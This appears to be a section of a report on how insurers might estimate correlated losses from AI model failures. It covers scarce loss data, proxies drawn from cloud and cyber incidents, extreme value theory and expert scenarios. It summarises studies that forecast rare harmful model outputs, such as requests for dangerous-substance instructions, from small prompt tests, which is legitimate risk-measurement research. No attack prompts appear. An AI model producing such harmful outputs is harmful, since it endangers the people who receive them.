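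Other firms have mostly issued warnings. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, by Bolivar, describes a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used AI models could cause correlated losses across industries and countries. The broker adds that these losses are hard to model with existing methods. The insurer Chubb tells its customers that AI may make losses more correlated.

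The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, listed AI loss scenarios for each type of insurance, including a systemic failure of automated vehicles. The scenario closest to the problem of accumulation, in which the listed liability losses add up across a reinsurance contract, is marked as removed. *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports that the surveyed underwriters rated the potential impact highest for professional indemnity.

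### Almost no losses to fit

Hurricane catastrophe models use more than a century of storm data. The two best-known specialist sellers of AI insurance have written policies for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish its losses on AI policies. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, concludes that there are too few AI catastrophes to fit a tail-dependence parameter directly.

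To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a shared model failure is below 1 in 200, an insurer would have to observe about 600 years without one.

Public records of AI incidents help a little. Leung and colleagues matched the threats in their study to 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. They found no incidents caused by gradual loss of accuracy, which seven insurance products cover, and many cases of deepfake fraud, which three cover. Such records show what goes wrong, but not how often customers would claim, how much the claims would cost or how many would arrive at once.

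Insurers therefore have to use substitutes for loss data. They can borrow figures from similar disasters, extrapolate from small tests of the models, or ask experts to construct scenarios.

### Borrowing from cloud outages and cyberattacks

Gomes suggests calibrating a model of AI catastrophes on cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model updates. An insurer can see how many customers a cloud outage affected, how long it lasted and perhaps what it cost, and assumes that a model failure would be similar.

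*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes two ways to model a single AI system's delays using the distribution of delays from an older machine. An analyst can add to that distribution a small chance ε of an extreme failure, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Or the analyst can start with the older distribution unchanged, refit it as AI data arrive, and drop it if goodness-of-fit tests keep rejecting it.

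Those tests are much better at checking ordinary outcomes than extreme ones. If ε is 0.1%, a record of 500 outcomes has a 61% chance of containing no extreme failures. The choice of ε then rests on judgement, even if the rest of the distribution fits well. The tests also check one system at a time, so they can't show whether many systems fail together as often as the borrowed model implies.

The main assumption is that AI failures spread as older failures did. This is reasonable for an outage, which everyone notices and which usually ends within hours, but doubtful for a model that gives wrong answers, because customers may go on using those answers for months. Leung and colleagues add that a hurricane's wind speed indicates its likely damage, whereas a faulty model has no comparable measure.

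Cyber insurance is also a weak source because an insurer that applies its catastrophe assumptions to AI is relying on other people's estimates. Reinsurance News' *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* reports that Lloyd's has warned its market that these assumptions are wide open to interpretation because there are no historical catastrophe losses.

Real incidents could show that a borrowed model is wrong. If an insurer expected 5% of its customers to lose money in a provider's three-hour outage and 20% did, it would have to revise the model. One outage would be enough to test the model's estimate of the share of customers affected, but not its estimate of the chance of a much larger event.

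### Extrapolating from small samples

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates events more extreme than any in the data. Under broad conditions, losses above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Its shape depends on one number, the tail index ξ. When ξ is zero, the chance of larger losses falls exponentially. When ξ is positive, it falls more slowly, and when ξ is negative, losses have a maximum.

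Small changes in ξ matter a great deal. Suppose an insurer's yearly loss passes a threshold once in ten years, and the distribution's scale is $10 million. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is then above the threshold by

(10 / ξ) × (100^ξ − 1) million dollars

This is $180 million for ξ = 0.5 and $690 million for ξ = 0.9. As ξ approaches zero, it approaches $46 million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI. A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no harmful answer, even though some prompts are more likely to produce one than others. Jones and colleagues estimate p, the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high against the score. They fit a straight line to these points and extend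 it to rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. On this line, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast p is therefore 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is useful to a developer who wants a warning, but an insurer needs more precision because a tenfold error can decide whether an event counts towards its 1-in-250-year loss.

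Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they picked to show a large error, their forecast of the worst of 2,050 prompts, based on a test of 250, was about 60 times too low. They propose training the model until its failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error 14-fold and 60-fold in two constructed settings, but an insurer can't retrain its customers' models.

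*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Forecasts from 30% of a set of harmful requests matched the results on the other 70% well. The set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the forecasts would work on new kinds of prompt.

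Small samples can also produce tail effects that do not exist. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how toxic a model's answers were with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the standard goodness-of-fit test did not reveal a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes about 1,570 observations beyond the threshold in each group. An insurer would need a very long time to collect that many severe AI claims.

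The first of those small-sample estimates had a 95% interval of 0.24 to 1.00. Across that range, the insurer's 1-in-1,000-year loss in the example above would exceed the threshold by anywhere from about $80 million to $1 billion.

Zhou also found that the tail of the toxicity scores looked heavy when it was not, because scores could not exceed 1 and many severe cases piled up near that limit. Insurance claims pile up at policy limits in the same way. In Gomes's simulations, ignoring a cap makes the estimated spread 10% too low when 5% of observations hit the cap, and 35% too low when 40% do. To correct for this, the analyst treats each capped value as a minimum for the true value.

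These studies forecast failures one model at a time, so they don't estimate the chance of joint failure, which the insurer needs. An insurer could give several models the same prompts and score each prompt by the chance that all of them fail. The two assumptions would have to hold for this joint score, and the test would have to include whatever kind of prompt defeats every model. If that kind were missing, adding more prompts of the same kinds would not reveal the omission, but a single joint failure on an unfamiliar kind of prompt would.

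### Expert scenarios and stress tests

The last substitute needs no data about the event itself. Experts describe a plausible disaster step by step, and the insurer works out what it would pay. For example, a provider updates its model, the new version misreads dates in contracts, and customers notice after six weeks. The insurer then estimates how many of its customers use the model for contracts, how many of those would lose money, and how much each policy would pay.

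Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have developed scenarios for cyber catastrophes. Trout and colleagues want similar scenarios for AI, each with a probable maximum loss, the routes by which losses would spread and the capital that the event would use up. They also suggest that the US Federal Insurance Office, which asks insurers to model a terrorist attack each year, could choose an attack that involves AI.

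A scenario gives the size of a loss but not its probability. An insurer can still use it as a stress test, by asking whether it would survive the event. To set a premium, the insurer also needs the probability, which it usually has to get from experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured interviews that first test how well each expert's stated probabilities match known outcomes. It also recommends modelling how the steps in a scenario depend on each other.

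Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers rated the risk of nuclear accidents remarkably well despite having very little data, and they credit the insurers' engineers and site inspections. The precedent is encouraging, but inspectors could return to the same reactor for decades, while the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, by Trout and colleagues' account. An expert's judgement of an AI system may therefore be out of date before the policy expires.

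Scenarios cover only the events that experts have thought of. Searching for failures, as security testers do, can reveal others. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that such a search shows where a model fails but not how likely those failures are in ordinary use.

A serious incident missing from every insurer's list of scenarios would show that the lists are incomplete. Smaller incidents can test individual steps in a scenario. For example, after the outages of 3 September 2026, an insurer could have asked its customers which services stopped, how long they took to switch provider and what the outages cost them, then compared the answers with its scenario. It could do the same after every faulty model update, including those that led to no claims.
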